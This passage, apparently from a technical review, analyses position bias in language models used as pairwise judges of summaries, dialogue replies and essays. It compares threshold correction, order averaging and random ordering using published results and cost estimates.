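The judge's probabilities may still show which text is better even when its verdicts always favor the same position. To use them, Liusie and colleagues reweight each probability p that the first text wins:

p̂ = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

The weight α is a positive number, chosen so that P(A) becomes 0.5. It multiplies the odds p / (1 − p), so a value above 1 helps the first text and a value below 1 helps the second. The first text wins if p̂ is above 0.5, which happens when αp is larger than 1 − p, or when

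p > τ, where τ = 1 / (1 + α)

Reweighting the probabilities therefore gives the same verdicts as moving the cut-off, τ. Half the comparisons must fall above τ, so, apart from ties, it is the median of the first text's probabilities over the whole set. The correction requires probabilities from the judge but no human ratings.

In this invented example, summary X is the best and Z the worst, and the judge strongly favors the second position.

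| First text | Second text | Probability that the first wins | Winner with cut-off 0.5 | Winner with cut-off 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 0.18 | Y | X |
| Y | X | 0.03 | X | X |
| X | Z | 0.38 | Z | X |
| Z | X | 0.01 | X | X |
| Y | Z | 0.18 | Z | Y |
| Z | Y | 0.03 | Y | Y |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the second text wins every time, so each summary wins two of its four comparisons. Three of the probabilities are at least 0.18 and the other three are at most 0.03, so any cut-off between those values gives each position three wins. With a cut-off of 0.1, which corresponds to α = 9, X wins four comparisons, Y wins two and Z wins none.

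This works perfectly if the bias is constant. In the model used earlier, the log-odds that the first text wins are d + b in one order and −d + b in the other. Across all pairs, these values are symmetric around b, so their median is b. Placing the cut-off there removes the bias from every comparison, so the two orders always agree.

If the bias varies between pairs, some verdicts still flip when the order is swapped. Suppose the cut-off for a large set of pairs is 0.1, but for one pair the text shown first gets a probability of 0.30 in one order and 0.15 in the other. Both values are above the cut-off, so the text shown first wins each time and the pair counts as a tie. Probability averaging would choose the text that got 0.30, since its average is (0.30 + (1 − 0.15)) / 2 = 0.575.

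When threshold correction gives a text both wins, averaging picks the same text. Text i wins both comparisons only if p_ij is above τ and p_ji is below it. In that case p_ij is greater than p_ji, which is the condition for averaging to pick i. The two methods therefore differ only on pairs that threshold correction leaves tied. Liusie and colleagues did not test averaging, so their experiment doesn't show whether breaking those ties would have improved the rankings.

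### First-place rates and correlations

The two largest judges were FlanT5-11B, a Google model trained to follow instructions on many language tasks, and Llama2-chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. The table gives first-place rates for the two prompts, and correlations multiplied by 100.

| Collection and quality | FlanT5-11B, first-place rates | Standard | Debiased | Llama2-chat-13B, first-place rates | Standard | Debiased |
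|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval coherence | 0.18, 0.24 | 44.2 | 45.3 | 0.31, 0.29 | 40.9 | 42.8 |
| SummEval consistency | 0.20, 0.24 | 37.2 | 39.7 | 0.37, 0.30 | 39.9 | 40.3 |
| SummEval fluency | 0.13, 0.17 | 30.2 | 30.7 | 0.18, 0.19 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| SummEval relevance | 0.23, 0.26 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 0.32, 0.26 | 45.3 | 47.1 |
| TopicalChat coherence | 0.25, 0.27 | 54.3 | 57.2 | 0.69, 0.65 | 32.4 | 32.5 |
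| TopicalChat continuity | 0.17, 0.13 | 42.2 | 59.5 | 0.73, 0.65 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| TopicalChat engagingness | 0.27, 0.29 | 54.7 | 59.5 | 0.67, 0.62 | 55.5 | 56.9 |
| TopicalChat naturalness | 0.26, 0.31 | 54.2 | 58.8 | 0.74, 0.68 | 33.5 | 38.4 |
| WebNLG fluency | 0.15, 0.19 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 0.23, 0.28 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| WebNLG grammar | 0.19, 0.21 | 44.8 | 44.6 | 0.38, 0.40 | 45.1 | 43.7 |
| Mean correlation | | 44.7 | 48.5 | | 41.2 | 42.4 |

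FlanT5-11B strongly favored the second text throughout. On SummEval, it picked the second summary in 74 to 87 percent of comparisons. The paper's main text mentions set-ups that chose the first option 80 percent of the time, but its SummEval tables show no judge choosing the first summary that often.

The SummEval table also labels this model 7B, although the experiment included no FlanT5 of that size. An appendix repeats the rates under the label 11B, with slightly higher values for consistency (0.25 and 0.29) and fluency (0.16 and 0.19). The differences are too small to change the conclusion that the model was strongly biased.

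Llama2-chat-13B favored the second text on SummEval and the first on TopicalChat. A threshold set on one dataset would have made the model's bias worse on the other, so threshold correction needs a separate threshold for each task.

Correction raised FlanT5-11B's mean correlation by 3.8 points, but nearly half of that came from TopicalChat continuity, where the correlation rose from 42.2 to 59.5. The average gain on the other nine qualities was 2.3 points. Llama2-chat-13B's mean rose by 1.2 points, and its largest gain was 4.9 points, on TopicalChat naturalness.

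The 17.3-point gain in Spearman correlation on continuity is large even for a small collection. With six replies and no ties, exchanging two adjacent ranked replies changes the correlation by 5.7 points, so the gain is equivalent to correcting about three such exchanges in every context. The smaller gains are less certain because the results have no margins of error.

Before correction, FlanT5-11B had a higher correlation than ChatGPT on TopicalChat only for engagingness. After correction, it was also ahead for coherence, continuity and naturalness, though by less than a point for naturalness. ChatGPT, which scored the replies one at a time from 1 to 10, had correlations of 54.7 for coherence, 57.7 for continuity, 37.9 for engagingness and 58.0 for naturalness.

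Liusie and colleagues suggest that larger judges may have done little better than smaller ones because their position bias was stronger. This fits the averages before correction, where FlanT5-11B was only half a point ahead of the 3-billion-parameter version. But after correction it still trailed the smaller model on all four SummEval qualities, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

### Pair accuracy and rankings

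The researchers also measured pair-level accuracy, which leaves out pairs that people rated equal. On SummEval consistency, correction raised FlanT5-11B's accuracy from 70.3 to 76.7 percent. The next table shows averages across the four qualities in each collection.

| Judge | Collection | Pair accuracy, standard | Pair accuracy, debiased | Correlation, standard | Correlation, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
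| FlanT5-11B | SummEval | 63.9% | 69.1% | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| FlanT5-11B | TopicalChat | 66.9% | 75.0% | 51.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | SummEval | 66.1% | 69.6% | 39.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | TopicalChat | 66.4% | 68.6% | 41.2 | 43.1 |

The accuracy figures appear to count each call separately, so a pair whose verdict flips with the order gets half credit. If so, standard accuracy equals the expected accuracy of judging each pair once in a random order, and adding the second order can't raise it. A better cut-off could still help by making the individual verdicts more accurate.

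For FlanT5-11B on SummEval, accuracy rose by 5.2 points but the correlation rose by only 1.4. A likely reason is that each summary is compared with 15 others. Even if most of its verdicts flip when the order is swapped, a good summary can still beat the weakest ones in both orders and rank near the top. A TopicalChat reply is compared with only five others, so each flip removes more of the evidence about its rank. On TopicalChat, the correlation rose almost as much as accuracy.

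The TopicalChat continuity results show how much information the standard cut-off can hide. FlanT5-11B's first-place rates of 0.17 and 0.13 mean that on average no more than about 30 percent of pairs had a consistent winner. Its standard accuracy was 60.5 percent, with flips counted as half right. If the pairs that people rated equal flipped about as often as the rest, it was right on at least about 85 percent of its consistent pairs. It was therefore fairly good at judging continuity but rarely picked the same response in both orders. Correction raised its accuracy over all pairs to 74.2 percent.

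Correction made almost no difference when there was little bias to remove. FlanT5-11B also judged whether WebNLG sentences conveyed the right facts, with first-place rates of 0.56 and 0.42. Its accuracy was 69.6 percent before correction and 69.9 percent after.

Correcting a strong bias didn't always improve the ranking much, though. FlanT5-11B was about as biased on SummEval fluency as on TopicalChat continuity. Correction raised its fluency accuracy from 60.3 to 65.9 percent, but its fluency correlation rose by only half a point. The number of opponents probably explains some of this difference, and the judge's ability to recognize fluency may explain some too.

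### Newer judges on the same benchmarks

FlanT5 and Llama 2 are several generations old. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 used newer judges on SummEval, and one of them also used TopicalChat. None of the three compares, in its main results, how well the same judge's rankings agree with human judgments when it sees each pair once and when it sees each pair in both orders. Zhang and colleagues compared one order with two, but on simulated data.

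In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) ranked SummEval summaries with a "soft" Bradley-Terry model, which fits hidden scores to the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. With all 240 comparisons per article, the average correlation over the four qualities was 46.1 for Qwen2.5-3B, 47.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 52.0 for Qwen2.5-14B.

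These results use the raw probabilities, but the rankings still benefit from averaging. Let Δ be the difference between the hidden scores of texts i and j, and let q be the probability that i wins in a given call. Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximize the sum, over all calls, of

q ln σ(Δ) + (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(Δ))

For a pair judged in both orders, q is p_ij in one call and 1 − p_ji in the other. Their mean is the averaged probability p′, so the two terms add up to

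2[p′ ln σ(Δ) + (1 − p′) ln(1 − σ(Δ))]

Entering the calls separately therefore has the same effect as averaging them first and entering the average twice. Once every pair has been judged in both orders, raw and averaged probabilities give the same results.

Raw and averaged probabilities can give different results when the judge makes fewer comparisons. Fathullah and Gales added comparisons one at a time, choosing the pair whose current order was most likely to be wrong, and counted how many they needed to reach 90 percent of the correlation from the full set. With FlanT5-3B as judge, this took 18 to 28 comparisons with raw probabilities and 14 to 20 with averaged ones, depending on the quality being judged.

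But each averaged comparison takes two calls, so averaging required 28 to 41 calls. For Qwen2.5-3B on consistency, fluency and relevance, raw probabilities required 23 to 35 calls and averaging required 32 to 49. Under this method of choosing pairs, a swapped call provided some information, but less than a call on a new pair. However, the target was a partial ranking, so these results don't show which method gives the best final agreement with people.

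Results from Qian and colleagues allow a rough version of the missing comparison. Their simplest method scores each text by its average probability of winning:

wᵢ = Σ p_ij / (N − 1)

The sum runs over the other N − 1 texts. As printed, the formula uses the raw p_ij, which comes from the call in which text i is first, so each text's score would leave out every call in which that text came second. The soft Bradley-Terry model instead uses probabilities averaged over both orders.

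Qian and colleagues attribute the Bradley-Terry model's better results to the way it makes all the comparisons fit a single ranking. But when every pair has been compared, the model ranks texts exactly as their average probabilities do. The fitted scores s satisfy

Σ p′_ij = Σ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

for each text i, with both sums over the other texts. The right side is larger for a text with a higher score, so the text with the higher average p′ always ranks higher. If both methods used order-averaged probabilities, their correlations would be the same apart from numerical error. They differ by as much as 13 points, which suggests that the simple method did use only first-place calls.

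On that reading, the table shows how adding the second-place calls changed each judge's mean correlation over the four qualities in each dataset.

| Judge | SummEval, first-place calls | SummEval, both orders | TopicalChat, first-place calls | TopicalChat, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.8 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.1 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
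| Mistral-7B | 30.7 | 34.1 | 35.4 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 26.1 | 33.2 | 19.0 | 31.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.6 | 43.6 | 31.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.6 | 44.4 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 15.7 | 21.0 | 17.0 |

Seven of the eight judges agreed more with human ratings on SummEval when they judged each pair in both orders, as did six on TopicalChat. The median gain was about 3.5 points on each dataset. Changes ranged from a gain of almost 13 points for DeepSeek-LLM-7B on TopicalChat to a loss of 4 points for Llama-3.2-3B, whose rankings agreed little with human ratings under either method.

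Both columns use the full set of calls, and the first-place method scores every text in the same position, so a constant bias affects all the texts similarly. If the judge instead saw each pair once in a random order, some texts would come first more often than others, which would probably make the ranking worse. The gains in the table may therefore understate what the second order adds to ordinary single-order judging. Some of the improvement may also come from using twice as many calls to score each text.

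The eight judges are small open models from 2024 or earlier. Even so, the best, Gemma-2-9B, beat FlanT5-11B's debiased result by about 10 points on SummEval and by less than a point on TopicalChat, although the prompts and ranking methods differed.

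## Why some smaller models gain little

In the experiment by Liusie and colleagues, threshold correction raised the mean correlation by 3.8 points for FlanT5-11B and 1.2 points for Llama2-chat-13B. The smaller models in the same two families gained less, with FlanT5-3B rising from 44.2 to 44.4 and Llama2-chat-7B from 29.6 to 30.2. Both smaller models did slightly worse on some qualities after correction.

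| Collection and quality | FlanT5-3B, first-place rates | Standard | Debiased | Llama2-chat-7B, first-place rates | Standard | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval coherence | 0.37, 0.43 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 0.41, 0.68 | 29.4 | 28.8 |
| SummEval consistency | 0.46, 0.47 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 0.17, 0.56 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| SummEval fluency | 0.39, 0.40 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 0.26, 0.48 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| SummEval relevance | 0.41, 0.44 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 0.18, 0.45 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
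| TopicalChat coherence | 0.47, 0.46 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 0.57, 0.56 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| TopicalChat continuity | 0.44, 0.44 | 49.4 | 50.2 | 0.26, 0.37 | 33.1 | 34.5 |
| TopicalChat engagingness | 0.50, 0.47 | 37.3 | 38.0 | 0.25, 0.22 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| TopicalChat naturalness | 0.49, 0.47 | 47.4 | 46.3 | 0.36, 0.35 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| WebNLG fluency | 0.46, 0.38 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 0.36, 0.37 | 22.9 | 24.3 |
| WebNLG grammar | 0.41, 0.36 | 41.8 | 42.3 | 0.53, 0.48 | 37.8 | 37.1 |

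A judge may gain little because it has little bias to remove. Another may have a strong bias but be unable to tell good text from bad, so removing the bias leaves nothing useful. A third may have a bias that changes with the prompt or the pair, so a single cut-off removes only part of it.

### Little bias to remove

FlanT5-3B's first-place rates in the table range from 0.36 to 0.50, so its cut-off needed little adjustment. Lowering a cut-off only changes verdicts from the second text to the first, so the share of verdicts that change equals the difference between the first-place rate and 0.5. On TopicalChat naturalness, the correction changed about 18 of FlanT5-3B's 1,800 verdicts under one prompt and 54 under the other. On continuity, it changed about 600 of FlanT5-11B's verdicts under one prompt and 670 under the other.

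FlanT5-3B's drop on naturalness from 47.4 to 46.3 could easily be due to chance, because it amounts to swapping two neighboring replies in about one of every five rankings.

The verdicts that change are also the judge's closest calls, and many of them go from right to wrong. On SummEval, the correction changed about 8 percent of FlanT5-3B's verdicts and raised its pair accuracy from 71.5 to 72.1 percent. If pairs with equal human ratings changed at the same rate as the rest, about 54 percent of the changed verdicts became right and 46 percent became wrong.

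FlanT5-3B was the best of these judges on most of SummEval, so its small gain is no sign of weakness.

### Bias without ability

FlanT5-220M, the smallest judge in the experiment, had almost no agreement with people to begin with. Its SummEval correlations were 4.0 for coherence, −0.2 for consistency, 0.2 for fluency and 2.8 for relevance, and its TopicalChat correlations ranged from −10.5 to 8.2. The paper lists the same four SummEval numbers for FlanT5-220M when it scored summaries one at a time, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. Liusie and colleagues give no results for this model after correcting for position bias.

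In the WebNLG tests, judges had to decide which of two sentences better conveyed a set of structured facts. The smaller models apparently could not do this, so correcting their position bias helped little.

| Judge | First-place rates | Pair accuracy, standard | Pair accuracy, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 0.89, 0.85 | 51.8% | 51.3% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 0.98, 0.90 | 48.3% | 50.2% |

For one quality, the correction changed between 35 and 48 percent of the verdicts, but accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. FlanT5-3B was right on 65 to 82 percent of pairs for every other quality, so the ability to judge depends on the task as well as the model.

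Averaging the two orders can remove a judge's position bias without making the judge more accurate. Suppose a judge gives the first text a probability of about 0.9 whatever the texts contain. It picks the first text in both orders, so half its verdicts are right. Now suppose the probability varies a little for reasons unrelated to quality, so that text X gets 0.92 when it comes first and text Y gets 0.88 when it comes first. Averaging gives X a probability of (0.92 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.52, so X wins. The judge now picks the same text in both orders and has a first-place rate of 0.5. But Y is just as likely to be the better text, so accuracy over many such pairs is still 50 percent.

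Most judges have some ability. Let m be the average strength of the judge's impression in favor of the better text, in units of how much that impression varies between pairs. Let c be a constant push towards the first position, in the same units. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the better text wins from first place with probability Φ(m + c) and from second place with probability Φ(m − c). Removing the push raises accuracy by

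Φ(m) − [Φ(m + c) + Φ(m − c)] / 2

When the bias c is small, the gain is approximately c² × m × φ(m) / 2, where φ is the normal density. The gain is zero if either m or c is zero, and doubling a small bias roughly quadruples it.

| Ability m | Accuracy without bias | Accuracy with a weak push, c = 0.2 | Accuracy with a strong push, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 53.9% | 51.3% |
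| 0.5 | 69.1% | 68.8% | 56.8% |

The weak push gives a first-place rate of about 0.57 when m is 0.5. That is about as far from 0.5 as FlanT5-3B's rates on SummEval. Removing the weak push adds only 0.3 points. Removing the strong push adds more than 12 points for the able judge and less than 3 for the poor one.

This formula fits the published SummEval accuracies fairly well. The predictions below use each judge's average corrected accuracy for m and its first-place rate under each prompt and quality for c.

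| Judge | First-place rates | Corrected accuracy | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 0.37 to 0.47 | 72.1% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 0.17 to 0.68 | 62.4% | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 0.18 to 0.37 | 69.6% | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.13 to 0.26 | 69.1% | 6.3 points | 5.2 points |

Llama2-chat-7B was less biased on average than FlanT5-11B and worse at judging. According to the formula, it would have gained 2.8 points with FlanT5-11B's judging ability and 3.8 with FlanT5-11B's bias, so its weaker average bias explains more of the difference between their gains. The calculation is rough because it treats every pair alike and assumes a constant push under each prompt.

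### Bias that changes with the prompt or the text

Llama2-chat-7B's average hides large differences between prompts. When judging consistency, it picked the first summary in 17 percent of comparisons under one prompt and 56 percent under the other, which differed by only a few words. For coherence, the rates were 41 and 68 percent. Their mean, 54.5 percent, would make the judge look nearly unbiased, even though it leaned towards the second summary under one prompt and the first under the other.

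A cut-off chosen for one of these prompts would make results worse under the other. Using a separate cut-off for each prompt makes the variation much less of a problem. Its main effect is then that several of the set-ups had little bias to correct. Llama2-chat-7B gained where its bias was strong under both prompts. For TopicalChat engagingness, where the rates were 0.25 and 0.22, its pair accuracy rose from 61.0 to 65.9 percent and its correlation from 36.3 to 39.7.

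Neither a cut-off nor averaging fully removes bias that depends on the text itself. Llama-3.2-3B may have this kind of bias. On SummEval, Qian and colleagues compare the model's scores averaged over both orders with scores that seem to use only the calls in which the summary being scored came first.

| SummEval quality | First-place calls | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 27.7 | 13.4 |
| Consistency | 5.9 | 0.5 |
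| Fluency | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| Relevance | 30.6 | 34.4 |

The consistency results look like a lack of ability, since the correlation is close to zero with one order or both. The coherence results don't, because the judge ranked summaries with some success when they came first, and adding the calls in which they came second halved the correlation. If the added calls had carried no information but varied about as much as the others, the correlation would have fallen only to about 20. They were therefore either much noisier or tended to some extent to reverse the ranking, and a constant bias towards one position would cause neither.

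### Small judges that gained more

Some small judges have gained much more than FlanT5-3B did. For example, averaging raised Llama-3 8B's mean correlation on News Room from 0.48 to 0.61. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports very different results for two models of the same size. Its method ranks texts with a merge sort in which the judge decides each comparison. The table gives Spearman correlations for coherence with one call per comparison and with the probabilities averaged over both orders, which doubles the number of calls. HANNA is a collection of short stories with human ratings.

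| Judge | SummEval, one order | SummEval, both | News Room, one order | News Room, both | HANNA, one order | HANNA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 32.9 | 55.6 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 15.6 | 16.2 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 54.2 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 37.8 |

On SummEval, Mistral-7B gained 7.3 points and Llama-2-chat-7B gained 0.6, less than its run-to-run variation. On HANNA, Llama-2-chat-7B gained more than Mistral-7B. Neither the number of parameters nor the model alone determines the gain.

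The pattern is clearer in essay scoring. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had five models compare student essays from two collections. School students wrote the ASAP essays, and people taking an English test wrote the TOEFL11 essays, which human raters graded low, medium or high. Each model explained its reasoning, then chose an essay or declared a tie. The researchers applied the tie-on-disagreement rule to 5,000 sampled pairs and counted a tie as 0.5.

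They then trained a small neural network called RankNet on these labels. The network takes a numerical representation of an essay and returns a score s. Training adjusts the network so that σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), the predicted probability that essay i beats essay j, matches the labels as closely as possible. Finally, they rescaled the scores to the official grading range.

They measured agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each error by the square of its size:

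κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that people graded i and the system graded j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Grading a low essay as high counts four times as much as grading it as medium.

| Judge | ASAP, verdicts that changed | ASAP kappa, uncorrected | ASAP kappa, corrected | TOEFL11, verdicts that changed | TOEFL11 kappa, uncorrected | TOEFL11 kappa, corrected |
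|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611 | 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 0.630 | 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 0.661 | 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 | 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 | 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |

The two judges whose verdicts changed most often on TOEFL11 gained most there, and GPT-4o-mini lost 0.006. Across the ten rows of results, the share of changed verdicts correlates with the gain at about 0.83, but most of that correlation comes from TOEFL11. On ASAP, Mistral-7B changed its verdict twice as often as Llama-3.1-8B and gained less. The test sets had only 1,100 to 1,300 essays, so differences of a few thousandths, including GPT-4o-mini's losses, may well be noise.

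The gains are small partly because position bias already averaged out in the uncorrected version, which presumably used one call per pair. The researchers sampled the pairs in random order. Scoring a pair as 0.5 when the verdict flips with the order gives the same label on average, so the correction removes only random noise. Training the network on 5,000 pairs would smooth out much of that noise anyway.

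Mistral-7B gained the most on TOEFL11 but still had the lowest kappa of the five judges after correction. A large gain can mean that a judge had strong position bias to begin with.

### Size, initial bias and judging ability as predictors

A judge's size does not reliably predict its position bias. The larger FlanT5 judge was more biased than the smaller one, but among newer models the smaller ones seem to be more biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that on MT-Bench the distance between the first-place rate and 0.5 ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and that small and low-cost models were generally the most biased. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested multiple-choice questions rather than text comparisons, and found that the small Qwen3-1.7B was also very sensitive to the position of the correct answer. A small judge today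 may therefore have more bias to remove than FlanT5-3B did.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* provides the best evidence that initial bias predicts the gain, although its judges chose scores from a rubric instead of comparing texts. The table shows how agreement with people changed when ten calls per text used a balanced set of score orders instead of one fixed order. Chi-squared measures how unevenly a judge chose among the five positions. Dividing it by the number of items, each a text to rate on one quality, makes the two collections comparable.

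| Judge | Collection | Chi-squared per item | Change in correlation with people | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | HANNA | 0.005 | +0.021 | No |
| GPT-OSS-120B | SummEval | 0.016 | +0.018 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HANNA | 0.05 | −0.009 | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SummEval | 0.09 | +0.011 | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B | HANNA | 0.13 | +0.076 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SummEval | 0.17 | +0.050 | Yes |
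| GPT-OSS-20B | HANNA | 0.29 | +0.075 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SummEval | 0.40 | +0.083 | Yes |

The four results with the strongest position bias also have the four largest gains. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because Qwen3.5-27B gained more than Qwen3.5-9B on HANNA but less on SummEval. On each dataset, the more biased of these two models gained more.

But bias predicts a gain only if the judge has some ability. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured this ability in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by having them score SummEval summaries one at a time from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.013 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.520 for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). Models of similar size differed widely, with Llama-3.2-3B at 0.078 and Qwen2.5-3B at 0.322. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a higher correlation than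 Llama-3.1-8B (0.375 against 0.293).

Qian and colleagues used four of the same models for pairwise judging, so their gains on SummEval can be set beside these scores.

| Judge | Correlation when scoring one summary at a time | Change in pairwise correlation from adding second-place calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | +2.7 |

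The one judge with almost no ability was the only one that got worse when each pair was judged in both orders. The other three had nearly equal ability but gained different amounts, probably because some were more biased than others. Four judges are too few to establish a rule, and a judge that does poorly at scoring single summaries doesn't always do poorly at comparing them. FlanT5-3B is an example.

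The TopicalChat results show why the gain alone is a poor measure of a judge's quality. With both orders averaged, Llama-3.2-3B had a mean correlation of 17.0 when the ranking used its probabilities and 19.8 when it used only the winners. Llama-3.1-8B reached 51.2 and 51.3. Neither model improved on its result with first-place calls alone, but only Llama-3.1-8B was a usable judge. Qian and colleagues did not test a Bradley-Terry fit without averaging, so first-place calls are the nearest available baseline.

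For some small judges, how the researcher turns the averaged comparisons into a ranking matters at least as much as the averaging itself. Mistral-7B rose from 35.4 with first-place calls to 40.4 with averaged probabilities, and to 48.4 when the ranking used only the winners of the averaged comparisons. Phi-3.5-mini rose from 31.9 to 35.8 and then to 43.2 with the same changes.

Researchers also need to check a judge's ability on the task at hand. Llama-3.2-3B, which barely agreed with people on SummEval and TopicalChat, reached a kappa of 0.608 on TOEFL11, ahead of Mistral-7B. On TOEFL11 it had a rubric and room to reason, while Qian and colleagues asked for a single letter. A researcher can measure a judge's first-place rate on any set of pairs without human ratings, but needs at least a small sample rated by people to find out whether position bias is hiding any ability.

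## The cost of the second call and cheaper substitutes

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, from N(N − 1)/2 to N(N − 1) for N texts. The table gives the counts for one prompt and one quality. HANNA's stories don't belong to separate source texts, so all 1,056 can be compared in a single list.

| Collection | Candidates in a list | Calls per list, one order | Calls per list, both orders | Total, one order | Total, both orders |
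|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 120 | 240 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| TopicalChat | 6 | 15 | 30 | 900 | 1,800 |
| WebNLG | 8 | 28 | 56 | 6,244 | 12,488 |
| HANNA | 1,056 | 557,040 | 1,114,080 | 557,040 | 1,114,080 |

The number of candidates affects the number of calls more than the second order does, because doubling the candidates roughly quadruples the calls. With a small judge, a collection like SummEval takes little compute even in both orders. In their 2024 paper on efficient comparison, Liusie and colleagues report that Mistral-7B took about one GPU-hour to judge each SummEval quality, so skipping the second order would have saved about half an hour. At the speed they measured on HANNA, the same model would take about 45 hours to judge the full set of stories. The second call costs more when the judge is a large commercial model that reasons before each answer.

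A cheaper design may be good enough for comparing systems on average, because position bias can cancel across many pairs. It is less suitable when someone needs the right verdict on one particular pair, since the bias can't cancel that way.

### Random ordering

The cheapest design judges each pair once, in random order. Suppose a researcher compares two systems on 500 questions, with a judge like those in Anand's trial, where a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first. Relative to a system's average over both orders, being shown first raises its chance of winning by 4.3 points and being shown second lowers it by the same amount. One system will probably come first slightly more often, but a typical imbalance shifts the win rate by only 4.3/√500 = 0.2 points. The uncertainty from having only 500 questions is about ten times larger, at 50/√500 = 2.2 points. Showing each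 system first on exactly 250 questions removes the imbalance.

A second call on the same questions can reduce the remaining uncertainty, but the same number of calls on new questions usually reduces it more. Assume that the two systems are equally good overall, and that the judge always names a winner and never changes its answer to an identical prompt. If a flip counts as half a win for each system, the standard error of the win rate over M questions judged in both orders is

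50 × √((1 − f) / M) percentage points

where f is the flip rate. Judging 2M questions once each takes the same number of calls and gives 50 × √(1 / 2M).

| Flip rate | 500 questions, one random order (500 calls) | 500 questions, both orders (1,000 calls) | 1,000 questions, one random order (1,000 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
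| 0.77 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Swapping is the better use of the extra calls only when more than half the pairs flip. Some judges flip that often, including Claude 3 Haiku on DevBench (0.77, last row), so it is worth swapping a small sample of pairs first to estimate the flip rate.

Judging each pair once in a random order gives the same expected win rate as averaging the verdicts from both orders, so it is enough for most comparisons between systems. Neither method stops a strong bias from pulling win rates towards 50 percent. New questions aren't always available, and each one requires an answer from every system. On a fixed set of 500 questions with a flip rate of 0.2, the second call doubles the judging cost but lowers the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.0 points.

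For single pairs, random ordering offers no protection. At a flip rate of 0.2, the coin toss decides one verdict in five.

### Swapping a pair or judging a new one

The same choice arises when a researcher ranks many texts and can't afford every comparison. In their 2023 experiments, Liusie and colleagues tested three ways of choosing a limited number of comparisons, with FlanT5-3B judging coherence on SummEval:

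- random selection, which draws from all 240 combinations of pair and order;
- no-repeat selection, which never judges a pair in its second order;
- symmetric selection, which always judges a chosen pair in both orders.

For the same number of calls, symmetric selection covers half as many pairs as no-repeat selection, but the difference in Spearman correlation was only about 1 point. No-repeat selection was marginally better than random selection when the budget was less than half the full set. The differences are probably small because a ranking improves slowly once each summary has been compared with several others, so losing half the pairs does limited harm. FlanT5-3B also had only a mild position bias, and the result may not hold for a judge that changes its verdict on most pairs when the order is swapped.

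Threshold correction, which moves the cut-off for declaring the first text the winner, helped more when there were few comparisons. In a small random sample, some texts are shown first more often than others, so position bias moves them up or down the ranking.

A better method of turning comparisons into a ranking can save far more calls than dropping the second order. Ranking texts by win ratio ignores the strength of their opponents, which matters when each text is compared with only a few others. The 2024 paper by Liusie and colleagues instead uses a "product of experts". Each comparison acts as an expert that assigns a probability to every possible difference between two texts' hidden scores. The most likely set of scores is the one that gives the highest product of these probabilities over all the comparisons.

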